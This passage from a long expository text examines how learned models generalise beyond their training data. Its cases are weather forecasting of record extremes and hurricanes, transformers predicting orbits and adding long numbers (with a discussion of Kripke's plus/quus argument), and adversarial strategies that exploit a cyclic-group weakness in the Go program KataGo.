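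The choice of reference data can also change which model scores better. Zhang and colleagues mostly scored the learned models against ERA5 but scored HRES against the European Centre's estimate of the weather at the start of each forecast. This is standard practice, and they also ran a comparison that scored all the models against the European Centre's estimate. But when Van Velthoven and colleagues scored everything against ERA5, all three learned models beat HRES on heat and cold records two days ahead. HRES did better on these records when the reference was the European Centre's estimate. On wind records that had actually occurred, HRES had smaller errors with either reference.

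### Learned ensembles

Newer learned models produce ensembles, so they can be compared more fairly with the physics-based ensemble. Wessel and colleagues tested two of them on heat records from 2022, and both gave better probabilities than the physics-based ensemble at every lead time up to five days. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for FGN, a learned ensemble also called WeatherNext 2.

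Part of that gap came from biases that are fairly easy to correct. After a simple statistical correction, the physics-based ensemble missed only 9% to 16% of the records, although its probabilities were still worse than those of the learned models. The result again depended on the reference data. In 2022, the European Centre's estimates contained 795,818 broken heat records and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. The learned models' advantage was inconsistent against ERA5. Measurements from 5,778 weather stations favored the learned models, but by a smaller margin. About half the station records were hotter than every forecast in the learned ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based one.

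Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles in the same year, using records up to 2021. Judged against ERA5, all four scored better than the physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records, and their lead on heat generally grew as the threshold moved further beyond the old record. Results for wind were mixed. But two days ahead, about 99% of FGN's improvement on heat records came from cases in which no record fell, where it had given a record less probability than the physics-based ensemble had. When a record did fall, FGN scored 3.1% worse than the physics-based ensemble on a measure of the whole forecast. There were only 28 heat cases at the most extreme threshold.

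Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 peer-reviewed comparisons and concluded that physics-based models are still generally better on records. Only a handful of those comparisons examined records, and almost all of that handful used learned models that give a single forecast. The review also left out preprints. Present evidence supports the claim that single forecasts from learned models understate records but, at least for heat, not the broader claim that learned models in general do worse on them. Wessel and colleagues add that their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation, because a learned model could have such limits and still beat the physics-based ensemble.

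A broken record may not be a new condition for these models. A temperature that is unprecedented in one grid cell in April may be ordinary in another cell, or in the same cell in June, and a global model trains on every cell and month. Sun and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of a failure to extrapolate because they removed the strong storms from the entire tropics. They chose their test storms by outcome, but that can't explain the gap between their groups of models, because all the groups had the same design and training objective and forecast the same storms.

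### Tracks and winds in 2025

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, report much better results for learned models on hurricanes. For about 90% of the 41 storms they scored from 2025, FGN forecast the storm's position better than the physics-based ensemble did. They turned each ensemble's predicted positions into a map of probability density and looked up the density at the storm's actual position. FGN's logarithmic score was better by 0.93 on average, so it typically put about 2.5 times as much density there (e^0.93 ≈ 2.5). They could score only the ensemble members in which their software found the storm, but it found the storm in more of FGN's members (79%) than the physics-based ensemble's (66%).

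FGN still underestimated the storms' strongest winds. The physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average.

This doesn't conflict with Sun and colleagues' findings. Chalumeau and colleagues selected storms that reached hurricane strength, a sustained wind of 64 knots, whether or not they were stronger than any in the training data. FGN had trained on decades of hurricanes, so most of these storms probably resembled storms in its training data. A lack of strong storms in training also did the least harm to track forecasts. Large-scale winds steer a hurricane, and those winds are not rare, so even the FourCastNet models trained without strong storms forecast the tracks well.

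A model can underestimate wind without having to extrapolate, so the weak winds don't necessarily support Zhang and colleagues. Hurricane winds in ERA5 are already too weak. FGN's developers trained it on ERA5 and then adjusted it on the European Centre's operational data, which has stronger winds, yet the strengths of its storms remained closer to those in ERA5. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that FGN partly learned the error from its training data. A model that learned this error would underestimate winds in familiar storms too, and training it on more hurricanes from ERA5 would not fix the error.

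FGN did well on a simple test of physical consistency. Across its forecasts, the rank correlation between a storm's lowest pressure and its strongest wind was −0.83, close to the −0.88 in the reference data. This test is looser than the balance equation because it requires only that storms with lower pressure tend to have stronger winds.

### Rain in Dubai

In April 2024 Dubai had roughly twice as much rain as the region's maximum in GraphCast's training data. GraphCast and AIFS, the European Centre's learned model, both forecast it well up to eight days ahead. Messori and colleagues report that a later study led by Sun attributes this to similar weather elsewhere in the world that was in the models' training data. The study calls this translocation, to distinguish it from extrapolation. The same thing happened when FourCastNet forecast strong Pacific storms after training on strong Atlantic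 ones.

If that explanation is right, a model trained on the whole world had already met rain like Dubai's, though a model trained only on Dubai's weather would not have. A forecaster deciding whether to trust GraphCast with the next locally unprecedented rainfall therefore needs to know whether similar rain has fallen anywhere else.

A learned model can forecast some features of an extreme event well and others badly. In July 2021, rain in the Chinese province of Henan broke the national hourly record. A few days ahead, GraphCast forecast where the rain would fall and how it would develop better than HRES did, but it underestimated the total, even in forecasts that started when the rain did. In December 2022, a cold front crossed the American High Plains and temperatures fell by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, learned models timed the front better than physics-based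 models, which moved it too slowly, but they smoothed out the sudden drop in temperature. The researchers who studied the front suspect that the learned models had picked up how fast such fronts usually move, which would have helped here but would lead to errors with an unusually slow front.

### Withholding a condition on purpose

Researchers can use Sun and colleagues' method on any learned system that they have the resources to retrain. They choose a condition, remove every example of it from the training data, train the system from scratch, and test it on that condition. They can't just train a finished model further on the reduced data, because it has already learned from the examples they want to withhold. They also need a control trained with the same amount of data removed at random, and a test on ordinary cases to confirm that the training otherwise worked. Messori and colleagues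 describe an early use of the idea by Scher and Messori in 2019. A neural network could reproduce a simple chaotic system almost perfectly after training on all of its behaviour, but did very badly on any part that the researchers had left out.

In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) used the method on StormGen, a model meant to give engineers who design flood defences examples of storms worse than those in their short local records. StormGen takes the first hours of rain from a real storm and generates many possible continuations. From ten years of rainfall over southeast Texas, the researchers withheld the 96 storm periods with the most extreme combinations of length and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. They then gave the model the start of each withheld storm and had it generate 32 continuations.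 For a typical storm, 34% of these came within a factor of 1.25 of both its true length and its true peak intensity, and this share did not fall steadily as the storms became more severe. From a single hour of Harvey's rain, the model produced 64 storms lasting between 32 and 96 hours, compared with 71 hours in the reference record of Harvey.

StormGen had an easier task than FourCastNet in two respects. The researchers set it to produce an extreme storm, whereas FourCastNet had to predict from the weather that a storm would become extreme. They also withheld storms by their combination of length and intensity, so the training data could still contain storms as long as some of the withheld ones, or as intense, but not both. The result is good evidence that StormGen can combine familiar features in new ways, and weaker evidence that it can exceed the range of each feature in its training data.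 Tsao and colleagues advise engineers to treat generated storms as scenarios, not as extra years of record, because generating a thousand storms doesn't show how often such a storm occurs.

Sun and colleagues suggest using a physics-based model to simulate hurricanes stronger than any on record and adding these to the training data. Giving more weight to rare storms in training can't help if the data contain none. If a learned model trained this way forecast such hurricanes well, its success would be due partly to the physics, so anyone relying on it would need reason to think that the physics-based model's equations and approximate rules hold for storms of that strength.

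The result can depend on how the tester defines the condition to withhold. FourCastNet looked fairly capable when its training data left out strong storms from one ocean, but incapable when the data left out strong storms from the whole of the tropics. Both results are correct, but they measure different abilities, because in the first test the model could still learn from strong storms in other oceans. Testing by withholding data also works only for conditions that somebody has thought of and that have already occurred often enough to test on.

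The experiment also doesn't directly test the model that people will use. A weather service would use a version trained on every available storm, and the unmet condition for that version is a hurricane stronger than any in the data. Researchers can't withhold such a hurricane because they have no examples of one. The experiment shows that this way of training failed at a boundary the researchers set at 988 hPa. Concluding that it will also fail at the edge of the record requires assuming that the two boundaries are alike in the ways that matter. That seems likely if hurricanes just beyond the record work the same way as those within it, as storms on either side of 988 hPa did.

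## Transformers that predicted planetary orbits and added numbers

Sun and colleagues' weather models could get a hurricane's strength roughly right while breaking a rule that real hurricanes obey. Nobody has a complete set of rules for hurricanes, so it is hard to tell how much such a model has learned. The rules for orbits and addition are short and exact, so researchers can check whether a system that gives right answers has also learned the rules.

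### Good orbits, bad forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict planets' next positions from their earlier ones. Its only training data was 10 million simulated sequences of positions, each from a different solar system with one star and up to ten planets. The network had 109 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

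The transformer predicted planetary orbits very well, even in solar systems it had not seen. A hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about one-thousandth that of a forecast that left each planet where it was.

The researchers had generated every orbit using Newton's laws, so they tested whether the network could give the force between a planet and its star, which depends on their masses and the distance between them. They first fine-tuned the network, or trained it further on a small set of new examples, using 1% of the true forces for the planets of our solar system. Its estimates of the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for the short formula that best reproduced its answers. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all of them were wrong. In one, the force was proportional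 to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses, and did not depend on distance.

The five formulas more likely mean that no short law describes the network's answers than that the network contained five laws of gravity. All five describe the same fine-tuned network, and the search program returns its best formula even when that formula fits badly. When the researchers ran the same search on a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law all five times.

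But that method had an easier task. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so nobody could work out the force on it from its positions alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two true forces from each test system in the training data. In the test on our solar system, they also scaled the forces so that the planet's mass didn't matter, but the network still did badly.

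A smaller test used three large language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions and ten true force values, and had to fill in 440 more. Most of the results were poor. However, the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so a model might have failed to apply Newton's law even if it had learned it.

### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one of the quantities that someone who understood orbits could work out. Vafa and colleagues' more general test, the inductive bias probe, examines how a network extends a handful of examples. In its simplest form it has five steps:

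1. Choose what should matter about an input, called its state. In a board game, this is the arrangement of the pieces, whatever order the moves came in.
2. Make many small sets of examples. In each set, give every state a random label, 0 or 1, so that inputs with the same state always have the same label.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each set.
4. Have all the copies label the same new inputs.
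5. Compare the labels that each copy gave to pairs of inputs.

Two measures summarise the comparison. R-IB, for respecting state, is how often two inputs with the same state get the same label. D-IB, for distinguishing state, is how often two inputs with different states get different labels:

$$\text{R-IB} = P(\text{same label} \mid \text{same state})$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P(\text{same label} \mid \text{different states})$$

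Suppose a walker starts at position 1 on a line and moves right (R) or left (L). The sequences R and RRL both end at position 2, and RR ends at position 3. Four copies of a network learn from four sets of examples and then label these three sequences:

| Labels for positions 2 and 3 in the examples | R | RRL | RR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
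| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The third copy got RRL wrong. R and RRL have the same label in three rows out of four, so R-IB is 0.75. RR has the same label as the other two sequences in five of eight comparisons, so D-IB is 1 − 5/8 = 0.375. A network that kept track of the position would have an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0.5, since the random labels for positions 2 and 3 match half the time. A network that gave every input the same label would also have an R-IB of 1, but its D-IB would be 0, so R-IB is not enough by itself. Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect on both measures.

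On a line with five positions, the next step their transformer rated most likely was always legal, but it scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. On the board game Othello, its top move was legal 99.9% of the time, and the scores were 0.70 and 0.62. The networks tended to treat different Othello boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that still allowed the right next moves. Predicting moves had required no more than that, so this is another case of a model fitting its data without matching the system that produced it.

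The probe can understate what a network has learned. A transformer trained on 20 million Othello games showed no apparent advantage on the probe over one that had never trained on Othello, which scored 0.71 and 0.84. But when both were then trained to predict which colour had more pieces, the one trained on Othello was right 95.6% of the time and the other 75.4%. A low score therefore shows that a network doesn't readily use the state when it has only a few examples to learn from, though it may still have useful information about the state.

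Orbits have continuous states, so for them the researchers replaced the random labels with simple functions of the planets' masses, positions and velocities. They compared the transformer's answers with those of a model that received these quantities directly. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones.

### Kepler's way and Newton's way

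In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute this failure to the network's design, not to transformers in general, and they changed three things.

Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 strips and given each strip its own code, as language models do with pieces of words. The codes started out random, so the network had no indication that strip 3,000 was next to strip 3,001. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network and found that it had learned only a rough map of space, in which a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud. The force depends on distance, which a network can't work out accurately without accurate positions. Using fewer strips helped, but Liu and colleagues mostly used plain numbers instead.

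With plain numbers, small errors also grew as the network fed each prediction back in as input, until the predicted planets fell into the star or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the positions during training made the network less sensitive to such errors. With the right amount of noise, plain numbers gave better predictions than strips at every training set size.

The third change was to how many earlier positions the network could see. Under Newton's laws, two are enough if the time step Δt is short and the star's mass M is known:

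$$\mathbf{r}_{\text{next}} \approx 2\,\mathbf{r}_{\text{now}} - \mathbf{r}_{\text{previous}} - \frac{GM\,\mathbf{r}_{\text{now}}}{|\mathbf{r}_{\text{now}}|^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

The last term comes from the force, which Liu and colleagues looked for inside their networks with linear probes. These test whether a weighted sum of a network's internal values reproduces a given quantity. In a network given two positions, the probes recovered the force almost perfectly (R² ≈ 0.999). In one given 100, they recovered the force less well (about 0.9) but the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (0.998). The first network seems to calculate forces, as Newton did, while the second fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues along it, as Kepler might have.

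The ellipse-fitting network predicted better because a long history averages out noise. Anyone choosing between the two networks by their past accuracy would have picked the one that doesn't use the force. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would do better in radically new conditions. This is plausible because an ellipse-fitter could not use the slight departures from an ellipse that led Le Verrier to Neptune.

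Their result doesn't fully repair the original experiment. They simulated one planet orbiting a star of fixed mass, whereas the star's mass varied tenfold in Vafa and colleagues' data, and a network would need more than two positions to infer it. Linear probes also show only that a quantity is present in a network, not that the network uses it, which is why Vafa and colleagues had preferred to test how a network learns. Still, the experiment shows that the same kind of network can learn different rules from the same orbits, depending partly on the designer's choices.

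### Plus and quus

In a book on Wittgenstein published in 1982, Saul Kripke described a sceptic who asks how anyone can tell which rule a person has been following. Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57 and she says 125. The sceptic replies that by "plus" she has always meant "quus":

$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x < 57 \text{ and } y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

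If so, she should have said 5. Every sum she has done fits both rules. She can't settle this by saying that she learned to count two heaps together, because the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* points out that Kripke was presenting the argument as it struck him when reading Wittgenstein, and did not endorse it.

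Quus resembles Goodman's grue, but the sceptic's doubt covers the past as well as the future. He asks what fact makes it true that she meant plus even yesterday. A developer usually has the simpler worry of what the system will answer next. The developer can run the system on 68 + 57 and see, but nobody can run it on all of the infinitely many other sums.

### Addition beyond the trained lengths

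Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply Kripke's argument to language models. They argue that if a finite history of use fits many rules, success on a finite test doesn't show that a model has learned the intended one, even when the test examples are new. Addition is a convenient test case because longer numbers don't change the rule.

They fine-tuned small and medium-sized models on 50,000 sums each, up to some maximum number of digits, then tested them on slightly longer numbers. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

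| Model and longest numbers in training | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small, 6 digits | 30.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 15 digits | 94.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B with extra number codes | 98.5 | 73.4 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B with digit positions marked | 91.8 | 72.9 | 34.2 |
| Lucie-7B, 30 digits | 98.6 | 13.6 | 2.3 |

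Without help, some of these models were nearly perfect at the trained lengths and others were not, but all of them collapsed just beyond.

A system can know the rule for addition and still fail at longer sums, just as a person who understands addition perfectly will sometimes slip in a sum of 1,000 digits. But slips would lower accuracy gradually as the numbers got longer. Lucie-7B was right 98.6% of the time on numbers of up to 30 digits, and if its errors were independent slips, it should have been right about 97% of the time at 32 digits. It was right 13.6% of the time at 31 and 32 digits, so whatever it had learned must have depended on the length.

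Barman and colleagues tried several remedies, including extra number codes that gave the model more information about each number's size and digits, and markers for the digit positions. The markers made it easier to line up the columns but did not show the model how to carry, and they helped most at the longest lengths. With the extra codes, the last digit of the sum could be read from one model's internal values with 84.8% accuracy, up from 12.7%, but that model still failed on longer numbers.

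They tested other remedies on a different task, deciding whether every number in a list is positive. Llama-3.1-70B, a large general-purpose model, did better when prompted to scan the list for a counterexample, but it still failed on long lists. Small transformers trained on each step of the scan handled longer lists than those trained only on the answers, but also failed when the lists grew long enough.

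### Abstraction and recursion

Barman and colleagues propose that evaluators test for abstraction (replacing particular values with variables) and recursion (applying a procedure repeatedly to its own output), two abilities that let people go beyond the examples they have seen. They tested ten open-weight models with between 135 million and 70 billion parameters. The models had general training and no fine-tuning for the experiment, but they are well behind the leading models of late 2026, and the researchers switched off the Qwen3 models' step-by-step thinking.

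To test abstraction, they took 214 school word problems and wrote a partner for each, with a new story and new numbers but the same calculation. In one original, a woman collects 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to write the formula, (a − b − c)d, and then use its own formula on a partner problem about a laboratory that sells ceramic blanks. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B scored 91.6% and 90.2% when they solved the partner problems directly, but 86.9% and 72.0% when they used their own formulas.

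When the largest number in each problem had 13 digits, these scores fell to 43.5% and 30.4%. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 59.3% to 2.3%, and OLMo-2-32B got nothing right. Most of the drop came from errors in arithmetic rather than abstraction. Qwen3-32B wrote the correct formula for 191 problems in both conditions. It calculated the correct answer to 181 of these with ordinary numbers, but to only 90 with the long ones.

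In a geometry test, the prompt stated a rule, such as the condition for three points to lie on one line, and the model had to apply it to 500 cases and answer yes or no. The researchers checked the working behind every correct answer:

| Model | Correct answer (%) | Correct answer with correct working (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.2 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 | 61.6 |
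| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.2 | 37.2 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 57.4 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.2 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 22.2 | 3.4 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 12.8 | 0.2 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.6 | 0.0 |

Half the answers were yes, so OLMo-2-32B's 57.4% is little better than guessing. The check on its working confirms that it rarely applied the rule.

The recursion test gave models a procedure that adds the last two digits and any carry, writes down one digit of the answer, and repeats with the digits that remain. They had to write out every step. Between 5 and 35 digits, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% to 39% and Llama-3.1-70B's from 82% to 0%. Even the correct sums mostly didn't come from the procedure. Asked for 55,900 + 40,560, Qwen3-32B wrote a zero at every step, which would have led to 100,000, and then gave the right answer, 96,460. Only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched its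 own written steps. (The paper is inconsistent about how often the steps were right. Its main text counts 24 correct runs among 90 correct five-digit sums, while an appendix seems to count none.)

These results show that a correct answer can be poor evidence that a model used a given rule. The model may still have used a different rule, since Qwen3-32B evidently had some other way of adding five-digit numbers.

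### Long sums in late 2026

The leading models add far longer numbers. On 31 October 2026, Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, gave ten language models 220 addition problems, 20 at each length. The strongest models ran at a high reasoning setting, and the set-up, as described, gave them no calculator.

| Model | Sums, 100 digits | Sums, 300 digits | Sums, 1,000 digits | Products, 2 to 20 digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
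| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20/20 | 18/20 | 19/20 | 120/120 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20/20 | 19/20 | 17/20 | 120/120 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20/20 | 18/20 | 9/20 | 120/120 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19/20 | 18/20 | 2/20 | 120/120 |

The collapse in Barman and colleagues' small models is therefore not a general limit of transformers. Gemini and DeepSeek failed mostly because they ran out of the space allowed for an answer. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 finished every sum, and their few wrong answers looked just like the right ones.

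An earlier study, *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), suggests what such errors may consist of. It tested 2025 models on adding numbers of up to 100 digits and writing only the answer. Every model that worked without tools became less accurate as the numbers got longer. Many errors came from misaligned numbers or from borderline carries, where a model carried from a column that added up to 9 or failed to carry from one that added up to 10. These two kinds accounted for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors and 62.9% of GPT-5's.

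In several models, errors in borderline columns looked independent. If each of n borderline columns goes wrong with probability p, the chance that a sum has no such errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. About a fifth of columns are borderline, so a sum of 75 digits has about 15 of them and one of 1,000 digits has about 200. If p is 1%, the chance is 86% for the shorter sum and 13% for the longer one, even though the model uses the same method for both. Once someone has measured p for a system like this, its results on short sums are quite good evidence about how it will do on long ones.

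Other errors were less regular. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because it processes digits in groups of three. A tester who tried only 30, 60 and 90 digits would have overestimated its accuracy. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports that a simple error formula predicted how two models' accuracy in addition would fall with length, but failed completely for Gemini Pro. The formula worked when the prompt made Gemini Pro follow one fixed procedure, which suggests that the model had been using different methods at different lengths. If so, success at one length is much weaker evidence of success at another.

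Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better in Bie and colleagues' test when it could run code, because it usually had a short program do the sum, and the program is exact at any length. The remaining errors occurred when the model didn't use the tool or copied the result wrongly, so its record with tools depends more on using the tool and copying the result correctly than on arithmetic.

### Dispositions, biases and shared practice

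Barman and colleagues answer several objections to their use of Kripke. One is that the woman meant plus because she was disposed to say 125 if anyone had asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* lists this appeal to dispositions as one of the two most widely discussed kinds of direct reply to the sceptic. Kripke thought it failed because meaning plus settles the answer even for numbers too long for anyone to take in, and because people are disposed to make mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* discusses these as the finitude problem and the problem of systematic errors.

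Barman and colleagues reply differently, by asking how you know you have a plus disposition and not a quus disposition. That is a fair question about evidence, but it doesn't show that no such disposition exists. If a network's weights and its way of choosing an output are fixed, they determine its answer to 68 + 57, even if no one has asked for it. Kripke's own objections also matter less here, because a bank that uses the network cares which answers it gives, not whether a wrong one counts as faulty addition or correct quaddition.

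The next objection is that a learner with the right inductive bias would extend its examples correctly. Barman and colleagues answer that although transformers can in principle carry out any computable procedure, this doesn't show they can learn to follow new rules. Their own experiments support the objection more than this answer suggests. Marking the digit positions raised accuracy from 0% to 34.2% on numbers three or four digits longer than any in training, and they credit the added bias with most of the gain. They also say that better results from stronger biases or tools would be consistent with their argument, because such aids add something beyond finite use. But then no success by a transformer could count against the argument, which is left claiming only that examples without any bias don't determine a rule. Few people would dispute that claim.

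Kripke's sceptic answers that an extension counts as correct because it survives correction by a community. Barman and colleagues argue that people belong to such a practice, while a model under test faces only a fixed list of questions. This contrast seems overstated, because a woman doing a sum alone has nobody to correct her at that moment, and developers do correct models after users report errors. They argue more convincingly that a community can settle that 125 is the right answer, but that this doesn't explain how someone is able to produce it or show whether they will get the next sum right.

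Kripke's argument does not predict the collapse on longer sums, although Barman and colleagues present the collapse as a prediction of the plus and quus problem. If the examples fit both rules equally well, the argument gives no reason to expect quus rather than plus. Only experiments could show that these models would fail, and the later models' success on sums of 100 digits is equally compatible with Kripke's argument.

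### Looking at how the sum gets done

Evidence about how a system works can sometimes settle whether it will succeed in new conditions when its past record can't. In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) had an AI agent write an addition procedure directly into the weights of two small language models. The agent could run the models only on sums of up to 12 digits. In ten separate attempts, the resulting model got all 3,000 test sums right, at lengths of up to 30 digits. When one of the two models was instead fine-tuned in the ordinary way on sums of up to 12 digits, it got 91.5% right at those lengths, 13.0% from 13 to 20 digits and none beyond that.

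The written procedures are still not quite addition. To decide whether to carry, they check only a limited number of columns to the right, and a run of five to eight columns that each add up to 9 can make them fail. In 545,454,545 + 454,545,455 = 1,000,000,000, the carry from the last column has to pass through eight such columns. Two random digits add up to 9 one time in ten, so a run of eight starts at any given place once in 100 million. The 3,000 test sums contain fewer than 30,000 places where one could start, so a random test like this would almost never reveal the fault in a procedure with an eight-column limit. Anyone who knows how the procedure works, however, can write a sum that might expose it.

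Mohsenvand went further and proved when a finite test can cover problems of every length. Sketchpad uses a small language model whose input is only three cells of a worksheet at a time. For addition, these cells hold the carry (blank or 1) and two digits (each 0 to 9 or blank), so there are 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 possible inputs. If the model handles all of them correctly and no other information passes from one step to the next, it will add numbers of any length correctly. Across all operations there were 2,446 possible inputs, and the model handled every one correctly. Sketchpad then solved all 220 problems in the comparison, three more than GPT-6.1 Sol.

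Mohsenvand also proved that no such test exists if each step can depend on all the earlier ones, as when a language model reasons in writing. For any finite set of tests, one can construct a system of this kind that passes them all but fails on some longer sum. Real models may not behave like this, but passing the tests can't rule it out. Sketchpad's guarantee depends on ordinary computer code that lays out the digits and moves the view along. If that code put a digit in the wrong column, the model could handle every step correctly and still give the wrong sum.

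## Go programs beaten by an unfamiliar strategy

Sketchpad's model had only 2,446 possible inputs, so Mohsenvand could try every one. The board game Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so testers can try only a tiny fraction of them, and their choice affects which weaknesses they find. Go programs had a serious weakness that a weak opponent could exploit, but games against strong opponents had not revealed it.

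### KataGo's record

KataGo is an open-source Go program that David Wu released in 2019. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program uses these outputs to look ahead through possible continuations. How much it looks ahead is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. KataGo learned from games against itself, called self-play. Training adjusted the network to predict the winner and the moves that looking ahead had favoured.

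Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, studied a version of KataGo trained on about 57 million such games. They estimated that it played like a weak professional without looking ahead, and better than any human with more than 128 search visits per move. KataGo is still very strong. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in July 2026, but he had studied it for months and received a two-stone handicap.

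### Training an opponent to beat it

Wang and colleagues froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program to beat it. This attacker could run KataGo's network to predict its replies but couldn't see the network's weights. It started from random play, so the researchers first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it improved.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without look-ahead, by getting it to pass too early. (A game of Go ends when both players pass.) The researchers added a rule against such passes, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games. They repeated the training against the patched program and got an attacker with a quite different strategy, which also beat the unpatched KataGo:

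| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No look-ahead | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With only 50 games in each of the last two rows, the difference between them could be due to chance. Looking further ahead clearly helped KataGo, but ten million visits take over an hour per move even on a high-end home computer. Even with a billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all five positions tested from games it had lost at a million visits.

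### The cyclic group

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. The new attacker placed a small group that looked doomed and lured KataGo into surrounding it. KataGo's stones then formed a closed loop, called a cyclic group. The attacker gradually surrounded the loop from outside and captured it.

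KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. Until late in the game, it could have saved the group with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find.

Wu hypothesises that information travels through the network much as it would travel around the loop, and that the network can't detect when it has returned to a point it has already counted. It would then count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe. Wang and colleagues found that changing the colour of one stone to break a loop could change KataGo's evaluation dramatically, even though it barely affected the state of the game. That is good evidence that the loop causes the misjudgement, but it doesn't show that double counting is the reason.

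The attacker was a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level, on an online server where it played over 2,300 games. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from its games and won 14 out of 15 against the strongest bot then on that server, a version of KataGo. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start.

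Go ratings are based on the assumption that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will usually beat C. But here amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beat KataGo, and KataGo was stronger than any professional. Nobody could have predicted this from KataGo's rating, however many games it was based on.

### Why self-play had missed it

Cyclic groups can form in normal play but very rarely do. In self-play, KataGo also played an opponent with the same weakness. If both sides evaluate a cyclic group as safe, neither is likely to attack it. When one did form, it may well have survived for that reason, and the result would then have reinforced the mistaken evaluation.

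It was still reasonable to expect self-play to find such weaknesses. Whenever one side finds a trick that works, the other can learn to defend against it, and mathematicians have proved that idealised versions of self-play converge on a strategy no opponent can exploit. But real training stops long before it has explored every possibility. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) notes that self-play seeks the most robust strategies, not every way of beating a given opponent. The attacker looked only for ways to beat KataGo and needed about a million games, less than 2% of the number KataGo had played.

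### Attempts at repair

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from cyclic-group positions that Wu had selected by hand. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 400 games against a version that looked ahead. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different cyclic attack. After this training, the attacker's win rate against the old KataGo fell from 97% to 56%.

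In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new attackers against later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. In the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. In the second, they trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo's convolutional network built up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might explain its trouble with large loops.

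| Defended program | New attacker | Win rate at 512 visits | At 4,096 | At 65,536 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic attack | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic attack | – | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | – | 59% | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 81% | 4% | – |
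| Vision transformer | Cyclic attack | – | – | 78% |

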